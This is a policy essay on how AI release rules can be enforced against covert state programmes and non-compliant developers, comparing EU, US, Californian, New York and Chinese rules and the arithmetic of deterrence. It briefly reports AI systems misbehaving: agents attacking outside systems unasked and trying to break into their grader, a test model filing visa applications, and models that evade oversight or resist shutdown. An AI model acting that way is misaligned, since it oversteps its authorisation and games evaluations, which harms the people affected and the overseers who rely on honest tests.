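# Enforcing AI release rules against secret state programmes and developers who do not comply

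## Release rules and the actors who may escape them

A release rule is a law, treaty term or voluntary commitment that sets conditions a developer must meet before making an AI model available to others. The developer may have to test the model for dangerous abilities, report to a public body, or get that body's approval. A common objection is that the developers who submit to testing are the ones who need it least, while a secret military programme or a defiant company carries on as before.

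In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Koonin (2026) sets out the objection that an international agreement would restrain the competitors of the most worrying states but not those states themselves. Democracies with open research and independent courts would comply, and outsiders could see that they did. Authoritarian states with closed research programmes could sign the same agreement and ignore it, since nobody could check. The reward for cheating would also grow over time, because AI ability converts into military and intelligence advantage. Koonin sees a similar weakness in domestic regulation. Bank supervision works because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, all of which the state can withhold. An AI laboratory that found its supervisor intolerable could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to download.

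A member of a Canadian parliamentary committee raised the same point, asking in a transcript on openparliament.ca whether the countries inside a treaty would just watch while Russia or China pressed on outside it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, favours binding tests but accepts part of the argument. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Qian answers that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. One of the fears behind the demand for a larger lead is that China has a secret advantage, which evidence about known models cannot rule out.

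How far the objection holds depends on what a rule attaches to and on which actor it has to reach.

### Training, internal use and release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a release rule under which a qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over the system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

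Release comes late in the process. The developer first trains the model, using computers to adjust its parameters, called weights, over an enormous number of calculations. It can then put the model to work inside its own organisation, which is called internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal use from development, when the system is not yet operational, and from release to customers or the public. They also point out that a released model produces user reports, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, while a model in internal use produces none of these. A regulator with the power to demand documents must therefore already know which company to ask.

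Developers may use a model internally for weeks before they release it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic ran Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Tests at the point of release come too late to prevent anything that goes wrong in those weeks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), before there was a prominent case to cite. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes such a case from the summer of 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the grader that was evaluating their performance.

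Release rules leave a wider gap for covert state programmes, meaning AI development that a government runs or sponsors and hides from other states. A government that trains a model for its own intelligence service and never releases it breaks no release rule, however dangerous the model is. Only a rule on training, internal use or hardware would apply.

Enforcement also depends on how a model is released. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, keep records and withdraw the service. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes the outage to the US government rather than to any technical or business cause. No government could shut down an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download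 and run the weights, and nobody can recall the copies. Safeguards weaken for the same reason. An article in Lawfare notes that Anthropic's measures to make a model refuse questions about biological weapons apply while the model operates under Anthropic's control.

### What training leaves for outsiders to see

Koonin's argument relies heavily on the claim that AI development has no physical signature. "A bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory," he writes. Whether this is true depends on the scale of the work.

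The scale of AI training is usually measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Training at that scale takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which somebody has to buy and ship. The chips also use a great deal of power and give off heat. An outside party with a reasonably accurate figure for a site's electricity supply can roughly estimate the computing done there. Wasil and colleagues concede that such estimates may reveal only large violations.

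Research on new methods can use far less compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of these innovations on hardware equivalent to fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in total, which is 10,000 times less than the earlier figure. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. However, practitioners report that many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so a group that wants to push the frontier must eventually move to larger, more visible machines.

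The bedroom laboratory is therefore a fair description of early research but a poor one of training at the frontier. Koonin's stronger point is that a data centre training a language model looks from outside much like one forecasting the weather. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think this problem can be solved. They find, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their scheme needs special hardware in those data centres and one further data centre that all sides have checked. It therefore works only if the inspectors know where the data centres are, and Scher names secret data centres as the hardest problem of all.

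### Five kinds of actor

Scher considers three threat actors. The first is a covert state project that is skilled at secrecy and may have secret data centres. The authorities may not suspect that it exists. The second is an established organisation, such as OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which the authorities know about and which generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or poorly resourced researcher, who may be motivated by ideology.

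Scher's paper concerns a treaty that would halt frontier research, so the offence it considers is continuing that research. A developer who breaks a release rule has done lawful research but released the model in a way the rule forbids. A worldwide research ban would put OpenAI and DeepSeek in the same position, but an American testing law puts them in very different ones. The list used here therefore divides Scher's established organisations into developers who comply, developers who cheat, and developers who publish weights from another jurisdiction, and it keeps his other two actors.

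A compliant developer runs the tests, reports the results and accepts the verdict. Anthropic is an example, by its own account. In September 2026 it committed to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, though no law required it, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the work has begun. But a developer's good faith does not make its models safe. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe. This counts against the first half of the objection, that willing developers have the least need of tests.

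A known developer who cheats has offices, staff and customers within reach of the rule, but skips, evades or falsifies what it requires. The line between this actor and the compliant one is not sharp, because reports suggest that one company can comply in one respect and evade in another. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind was voluntarily sharing models with national testing bodies, while civil society groups worried that it was failing its public safety commitments through a novel way of releasing new models. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article by Gallagher, makes the broader charge that the leading companies, including Anthropic, do not follow their own rules. These are allegations about promises, and a company that does not fully keep a promise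 may still obey a statute.

A developer that publishes weights from another jurisdiction may break no law that applies to it. Chinese companies are the leading example. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains their openness as a commercial strategy that gave up revenue but gained trust and users around the world. CEPS (2026), a Brussels policy institute, estimated that open models match a new frontier ability after about six months. A testing regime that covers only hosted American models may therefore delay public access to a dangerous ability without preventing it. The developer's home government is better placed to intervene. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on some AI technologies, although it remains unclear what would count as exporting a model. The term "non-compliant developer" covers both these foreign developers and known developers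 who cheat.

Scher gives a hypothetical example of a covert state programme, a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The real precedents are the nuclear programmes of Iraq, North Korea and Libya, which Koonin notes all evaded international inspectors for a time. However, nuclear work needs enrichment plants and reactors, which are harder to disguise than a data centre.

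The small group with few resources might be a handful of academics with rented machines. Koonin thinks a credit card and a cloud account would be enough for a determined actor. Scher is more sceptical, and expects such a group to progress slowly or through an entirely new approach, if it progresses at all. His estimate applies to inventing frontier methods. A group that only wants to use a dangerous ability can start from published weights, and running a finished model takes relatively few chips.

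### Four steps of enforcement

Enforcement means whatever prevents, stops or punishes a breach. Against any of these actors it has to get through four steps:

1. The rule applies to the actor and to what the actor did.
2. Somebody detects the breach.
3. Somebody attributes it, tying it to a particular actor with enough confidence to act.
4. A penalty reaches that actor.

A release rule can fail because it does not bind its signatories or does not cover every developer. In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which states their belief that each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with the agreements that the US government negotiates before it lets a risky foreign investment proceed. Those agreements must by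 law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, whereas the article finds nothing in the accord that legally compels a signatory to change its behaviour. The US review framework of August 2026 was also voluntary and left out open-weight developers, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense*. In China, binding duties depend on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public on the mainland, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

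Verification is the means by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping a rule. It involves both detection and attribution, and detection can succeed without attribution. A satellite may pick up the heat of an undeclared building without revealing who runs it or what the machines inside are doing, and a shell company can hide who bought the chips. A published model is easier to attribute, since the developer usually puts its name on the download page.

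The final step, responding to a breach, has had less attention. Wasil and colleagues list ten ways of detecting a breach but leave the response to future work. The options for responding depend largely on where the offender is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a state with no frontier developer cannot regulate models where they are made, and that its leverage lies in its market, regional influence and regulatory activity. Exclusion from a market penalises a company that sells there, but not one that gives its weights away.

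The probabilities of success at each step multiply. If each of the four steps works four times in five, all four work only about two times in five (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). If three are certain and detection succeeds one time in ten, the whole chain succeeds one time in ten, and a fine of $10 million deters a calculating offender about as much as a certain loss of $1 million. Scher guesses that if a treaty made frontier research a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative and dependent on credible enforcement. The figure also concerns people and companies who fear prosecution, whereas officials in a covert programme act on their government's orders and have little to fear from its courts.

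The table applies the four steps to the five actors. The entries are judgements based on the cases above, and they assume a binding national rule on release and an equivalent treaty for states.

| Actor | Rule applies | Breach detected | Breach attributed | Penalty reaches the actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant developer | Yes | Yes, largely from its own reports | Yes | Yes, though seldom needed |
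| Known developer who cheats | Yes | Likely to fail for internal use and falsified tests | Yes | Yes |
| Developer abroad who publishes weights | Likely to fail without a presence in the market | Yes, publication is open | Yes | Likely to fail, and the weights stay in circulation |
| Covert state programme | Likely to fail, since it releases nothing | Likely to fail if the data centre is secret | Uncertain | Likely to fail, since only other states can impose one |
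| Small group with few resources | Uncertain, since it may fall below a compute threshold | Likely to fail | Uncertain | Yes, if a cooperating state can find the people |

Secret state programmes and defiant companies need different remedies, though the objection treats them as one problem. More inspectors would help against a company that falsifies its tests, but not against a foreign developer who publishes openly. Heavier fines would deter neither that developer nor a government that believes its data centre will stay hidden.

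## What brings a model under a rule, and what does not

A release rule applies when a specified event occurs and the actor responsible belongs to the group the rule covers. The event might be a sale in Europe, a training run above a certain size or the launch of a public chatbot. The group might be every company in a market, or only the companies that signed a document. An actor that avoids the event or is outside the group has no obligations under the rule.

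### Offering a model in the European Union

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, since August 2025. The duties apply when a provider places a model on the market, which under Article 3 means first making it available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay. They apply regardless of the provider's home country, so a company in California or Hangzhou comes under the Act if it offers its model in the Union and can avoid the Act by not offering it there.

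Every such provider must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission can add models below that threshold.

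A provider can estimate the computation before training begins, because it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which the model learns. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just over the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it.

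A company that plans to sell a model in Europe may therefore have to give notice while the model is still in training. But the Act defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market, so a company that trains a model purely for its own use is not a provider and does not have to give notice.

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a provider who publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence need not supply the technical documentation, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so on paper, providers of the most capable open-weight models have the same duties as providers of hosted ones. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

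### The American order and accord

Under the US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), no event obliges a developer to act. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", the selected organisations that receive it early.

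The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, so officials cannot use it to make the voluntary scheme compulsory. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the government keeps its other powers. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government used an export control order to take Anthropic's frontier models offline in the June shutdown. The same developer can therefore face a voluntary review under one instrument and a binding prohibition under another.

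The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave expert help with a biological weapon would not be covered. Cheaper models may not be covered either. According to a Politico report relayed in Semafor's *View*, the vetting would apply only to top-tier products from US developers.

The administration completed the framework by early August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish test results or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model, but if another company said nothing, an outsider could not tell whether it had passed, failed or not taken part. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to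 publish the framework.

Semafor's columnist is less troubled by the secrecy. He thinks the review mainly gives the government a head start on what is coming, including abilities useful for offensive cyber operations, and that nobody expects it to certify a model as safe. This is a fair defence of a confidential briefing but a weaker one of a release rule, because a developer needs to know when the rule applies. De Mooy proposes a compromise from export control, where governments have long published technical thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, while keeping their assessment methods classified. With a public threshold for computation or ability, developers could know whether they faced review without the government revealing its tests.

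The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 starts earlier in a model's development. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies promise to monitor the abilities and alignment of their models "during training and deployment". They also promise an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both.

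These promises apply before a model is released, and a signatory could hardly argue that they lapse while it uses the model internally. But the accord is voluntary, and some companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two signatories could therefore keep the same promise with very different tests.

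### State laws in America, and China's rule on public services

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report on a new model before or when it deploys it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A laboratory with billions in investment but nothing yet on sale would not have to publish a framework, however large its training runs.

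New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, with the same computation and revenue thresholds, but New York allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Illinois legislature also passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and a federal draft followed in June 2026.

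China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public on the mainland. If the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model and use it in-house without a security assessment under these measures.

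### Exclusions for defence and national security

A model held by a government may escape all of these rules. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act explicitly excludes AI systems when someone markets or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The same paragraph says that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

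The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells one model to the public and to a defence ministry cannot use the military contract to escape its duties on the public version. If a ministry later hands a military system over to the police or a hospital, the system comes under the Act. The exclusion refers to "AI systems", which the Act distinguishes from the models inside them, so it is less clear whether it would cover a general-purpose model sold on its own and only to an army. A ministry that trains a model and keeps it does not need the exclusion, because it has placed nothing on the market.

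The EU had a constitutional reason for this, since its founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. The Act's preamble also states that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI, but no international agreement yet requires testing of military models or limits their training.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention is open to countries outside Europe and is directed first at public authorities, but Article 3 provides that "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the convention. A state may also choose whether to apply it to activities that protect national security interests. A state that chooses not to must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions, but this does not require it to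 declare a model or have it tested.

Suppose a defence ministry secretly trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in its own data centre and uses it to find weaknesses in foreign networks. If the ministry is in an EU country, the AI Act does not apply, and the Council of Europe convention excludes defence. If it is Chinese, it falls outside the rules for services offered to the mainland public, because it has offered none. If it is American, the June order does not require testing of a model that an agency builds for itself, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

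In each case the covert state programme lies outside the rule without breaking it. Even if other states found its data centre by satellite and correctly identified the owner, they would have no violation to cite. This weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. Iraq, North Korea and Libya had joined a treaty that forbade what they were doing, so discovery exposed a breach, whereas better intelligence about AI would expose an activity that is lawful even if other governments fear it.

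### Models used only by their developer

Internal use is a different kind of gap, because the rule often already covers the developer, but the event that triggers its requirements has not yet happened. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it and releasing it to partners at the same time. If the June order had been in force then, and Anthropic had given the government the full 30 days before the announcement, the review would have begun after at least 12 days of internal use.

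The EU Act is ambiguous about such cases. According to its preamble, the duties on models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory might use an unreleased model to write much of the code for its next commercial one, and it is debatable whether that work is "essential" to the later product. Once a provider places a model with systemic risk on the market, Article 55 requires it to assess risks from the model's development as well as from its use, but this duty does not cover a model that the developer intends to keep for itself.

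California goes furthest among the binding laws. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office in writing. The state therefore learns something about unreleased models, but developers write the assessments themselves and don't need anyone's approval to continue.

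### Bills and recommendations up to December 2026

Congress had not passed comprehensive AI legislation by 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as acting without it. The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It would cover developers who train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

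The bill would cover unreleased models in two ways. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a July summary from Rep. Trahan's office, states that large developers would have to report catastrophic risk from their models, including from internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power depends heavily on the reporting duty, because the Secretary would have little other evidence of the risk from a model in internal use.

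Trahan was rewriting the bill in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. That work happens almost entirely inside the developer, so a rule triggered by release would not cover it. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the revision would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

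Other proposals use a model's abilities instead of a compute threshold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress had created a federal agency for AI risks. Crowell & Moring list some of its criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Such criteria track the danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it.

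None of these bills will be easy to enact. Any that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in January, and their sponsors must introduce them again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even a united Democratic party would therefore need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

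The US Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials Trump appointed to settle the government's approach, had produced no rule either. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. It is also planning a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The system would respond to incidents whether or not the developer had released the model. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

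A definition of the technology may come sooner. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered his science adviser to propose, within 60 days, legislative language defining "Super Intelligence", IANS reported. That put the deadline at 28 November. Later laws could use a statutory definition as their trigger, but the order requires only a proposal.

### What an earlier trigger would have to verify

A rule that applied from the start of training would cover a model before anyone could use it, but the regulator would have to verify how much computation a developer used, and for what. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak and training achieves 40 per cent of this, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days. The regulator could use purchase records and electricity bills to confirm that the chips existed and were busy,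 but not that they were all training one model. A developer could claim that the chips spent a third of that time serving customers, which would reduce the apparent total to 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, below the American thresholds.

The regulator would therefore have to check the work itself, and add up training runs that a developer had split between sites or spread over several months. The rule would also cover failed experiments and models that never leave the laboratory. Nobody can fully measure the abilities of a model that does not yet exist, but early on the rule can require notice, security and a plan for later tests.

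A trigger at internal use would burden fewer projects, because the rule would not apply until somebody put the model to work. The date of first use would be hard to establish, since developers have to run a model to test it, and a company could describe months of useful work as testing. A workable rule would need a sharper line, such as the first time staff outside the evaluation team receive access, or the first time the model can act on the company's own systems. An inspector would then have to verify which models exist, who can use them and what permissions each model has. Access records could show much of this if the company had not altered them, and the inspector could check them against interviews with staff. The inspector would have to visit more than once, because a developer could widen a model's permissions after a visit.

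Neither change would cover a covert state programme while the exclusions for defence and national security remained. Removing only the exclusions would not constrain the programme either, because a ministry could comply with a release rule by never releasing anything. To bring the programme under a rule, governments would have to remove the exclusions and accept duties that apply during training or internal use.

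A state's parliament could do this through domestic law by requiring a cleared inspector to examine military models and report to a committee in secret. The inspector would have to verify that the armed forces had listed every model, which is feasible with legal access to budgets, sites and personnel. This could make the state's own programme safer, but a rival government would have no reason to trust the result.

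A treaty would aim to give that assurance, but verifying compliance would be much harder. The parties would have to check that each declared site was doing only permitted work and that no undeclared site existed. They would have a fixed list of declared sites to examine, but looking for undeclared ones would mean searching a state's whole territory, and perhaps data centres that it rents abroad.

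The table gives the position in early December 2026 and adds the FRONTIER Act as the most developed federal bill.

| Rule | Trigger | Main exclusions | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market, with heavier duties above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Military, defence and national-security systems; research before marketing; purely internal processes; some duties for open-source models without systemic risk | Yes |
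| Council of Europe AI convention | Activities in the life cycle of an AI system that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | National defence; national security, if the state so chooses; most research before a system is available for use | Only states that ratify it, once it is in force |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | The developer's choice to submit a model, and designation under a classified cyber benchmark | Developers who do not volunteer; dangers other than cyber | No |
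| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Training and deployment of frontier models by a signatory | Companies that did not sign; governments' own models | No |
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with a report due at deployment | Smaller models; heavier duties for developers with revenue of $500 million or less; risks from lawful federal activity | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's, with the same thresholds | Developers below the thresholds | From 1 January 2027 |
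| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Offering a service to the public on the mainland, with assessment and registration if it can shape opinion | Development and use without a public service on the mainland | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with reports on internal use and emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Developers below the threshold | No, unless Congress enacts it |

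## Making known developers comply

A state has many ways to act against a developer with offices, bank accounts and paying customers. It must still discover that the developer broke a rule, and then impose a penalty that outweighs what the developer gained from the breach. The European Union has the most complete procedure for doing this with general-purpose models, and the Commission has had the power to use it since 2 August 2026.

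### From a request for information to a ban

People outside the regulator are often the first to suspect a violation. Article 89 of the EU AI Act lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has also opened a complaint tool and a tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

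The AI Office can then demand documents under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines. A provider that ignores the request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined for that alone. This helps the regulator because withholding a document is usually easier to prove than inadequate safety testing.

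If the documents do not settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. But evaluating a model reveals little about which tests the company ran earlier or which results it left out. Mondaq also describes powers to inspect premises and interview people, but these apply to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and the Act's provisions on general-purpose models contain no equivalent.

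The Commission can then require the provider to correct the breach or reduce the risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. For a hosted model, withdrawal means switching off the service for European customers.

Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could therefore face a fine of up to 30 per cent of its turnover. A laboratory with no revenue could face a fine of at most €15 million, which may be far less than it spent on training.

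The American state laws set much lower maximum penalties. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. The penalty applies to large developers that fail to publish a required document, make certain false statements about risk, fail to report an incident or don't follow their published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

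### When a breach pays

Suppose a developer skips a required test and gains an amount G, perhaps by launching before a rival. With probability p, the authorities catch and penalise it, and it then pays a fine F and loses sales worth L. The expected cost of the breach is p(F + L). For a company that cares only about expected profit, the breach does not pay when

G ≤ p(F + L), or equivalently p ≥ G / (F + L).

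A hypothetical company has a turnover of $40 billion. The maximum European fine is 3 per cent of that, so F = $1.2 billion, and the company gains G = $0.5 billion by skipping the test. If the fine is all it can lose, p must be at least 0.5 / 1.2 ≈ 0.42. If it would also lose $8 billion of sales, p need only be 0.5 / 9.2 ≈ 0.054, or about one chance in 18.

A probability of 0.42 is hard to achieve. The regulator has to detect the breach, prove it and defend the penalty in court. If each step succeeds three times in four, the probability that all three succeed is just over 0.42.

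The lower figure of 0.054 assumes that every proven breach leads to the loss of the market. The Commission describes withdrawal as a measure for extreme cases, so a company might reasonably put the chance of withdrawal at one in ten. The expected loss of sales is then $0.8 billion, and p must be at least 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25. The fine could also be smaller, because 3 per cent is a maximum. The table compares these cases, keeping G at $0.5 billion.

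| What the company loses if caught | Expected loss if caught | Smallest p that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine and certain loss of $8 billion in sales | $9.2 billion | 0.054 |
| Maximum EU fine and a one-in-ten chance of losing those sales | $2.0 billion | 0.25 |
| Maximum EU fine only | $1.2 billion | 0.42 |
| One tenth of the maximum EU fine | $0.12 billion | None |
| One violation at California's maximum | $0.001 billion | None |
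| Nothing that the regulator can collect or block | 0 | None |

In the last three rows, the company profits even if the regulator is certain to catch it. California would have to prove 500 separate violations, each at the maximum penalty, to match the gain. A state penalty this size cannot deter a breach worth hundreds of millions of dollars, though it can embarrass a company, and a court case can expose the company's documents.

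Confiscating the gain would lower the required p. If the company must surrender the $0.5 billion as well as pay the $1.2 billion fine, the required p falls to 0.5 / 1.7 ≈ 0.29. Delaying the fine would raise it. If there is no confiscation, the fine comes three years after the breach and the company discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the fine is worth about $0.9 billion at the time of the decision, and the required p rises to about 0.55.

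The formula leaves out some of the reasons developers obey or break the law. Managers may obey because they think they should, or because they fear for their reputation or their staff. Others may believe they are in a race for superintelligence, and so may value a few months' lead at far more than $0.5 billion. Many breaches are careless rather than planned. G is then the money and time the company saved on safeguards, and a penalty works by making carelessness cost more than the safeguards.

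### Why a fine needs something to seize

A developer with no assets or sales within the regulator's reach can ignore the fine and has no local market to lose, so F and L are both zero in practice. The condition for compliance becomes G ≤ 0, so any gain makes a breach worthwhile. This holds however good the regulator is at detecting breaches, and even if the fine rises from 3 to 30 per cent of turnover.

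*Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) cites a precedent from data protection. Five European regulators fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI about €100 million in total. Clearview has refused to pay or to delete the Europeans' data, and Cerqueira Da Costa argues that the EU has no hold over its operations. He expects the same problem with foreign open-weight developers that have no European revenue.

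A company with a European business can also give up part of it. Cerqueira Da Costa describes how Meta declined to release some models officially in the EU rather than bear the cost of meeting its obligations. A regulator's leverage over such a company is therefore limited to what the European market is worth to it, which is much more for a company that sells subscriptions across Europe than for one whose main customers are elsewhere.

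California acted in advance to reduce the risk that OpenAI would leave. The company needed the state's cooperation to restructure in 2025, because the attorney general oversees charitable assets. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the state obtained safety concessions and a commitment that the company would stay in California. A laboratory's threat to move abroad is weaker when it has made such a promise in exchange for something it needed.

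### The record up to December 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described this as the EU's first action to enforce the Act, a few weeks after incidents at several large laboratories. Mätzler dates the letters to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. Mätzler reports that they were headed "Simple request for information", but a provider of a general-purpose model has to answer an Article 91 request whatever its heading.

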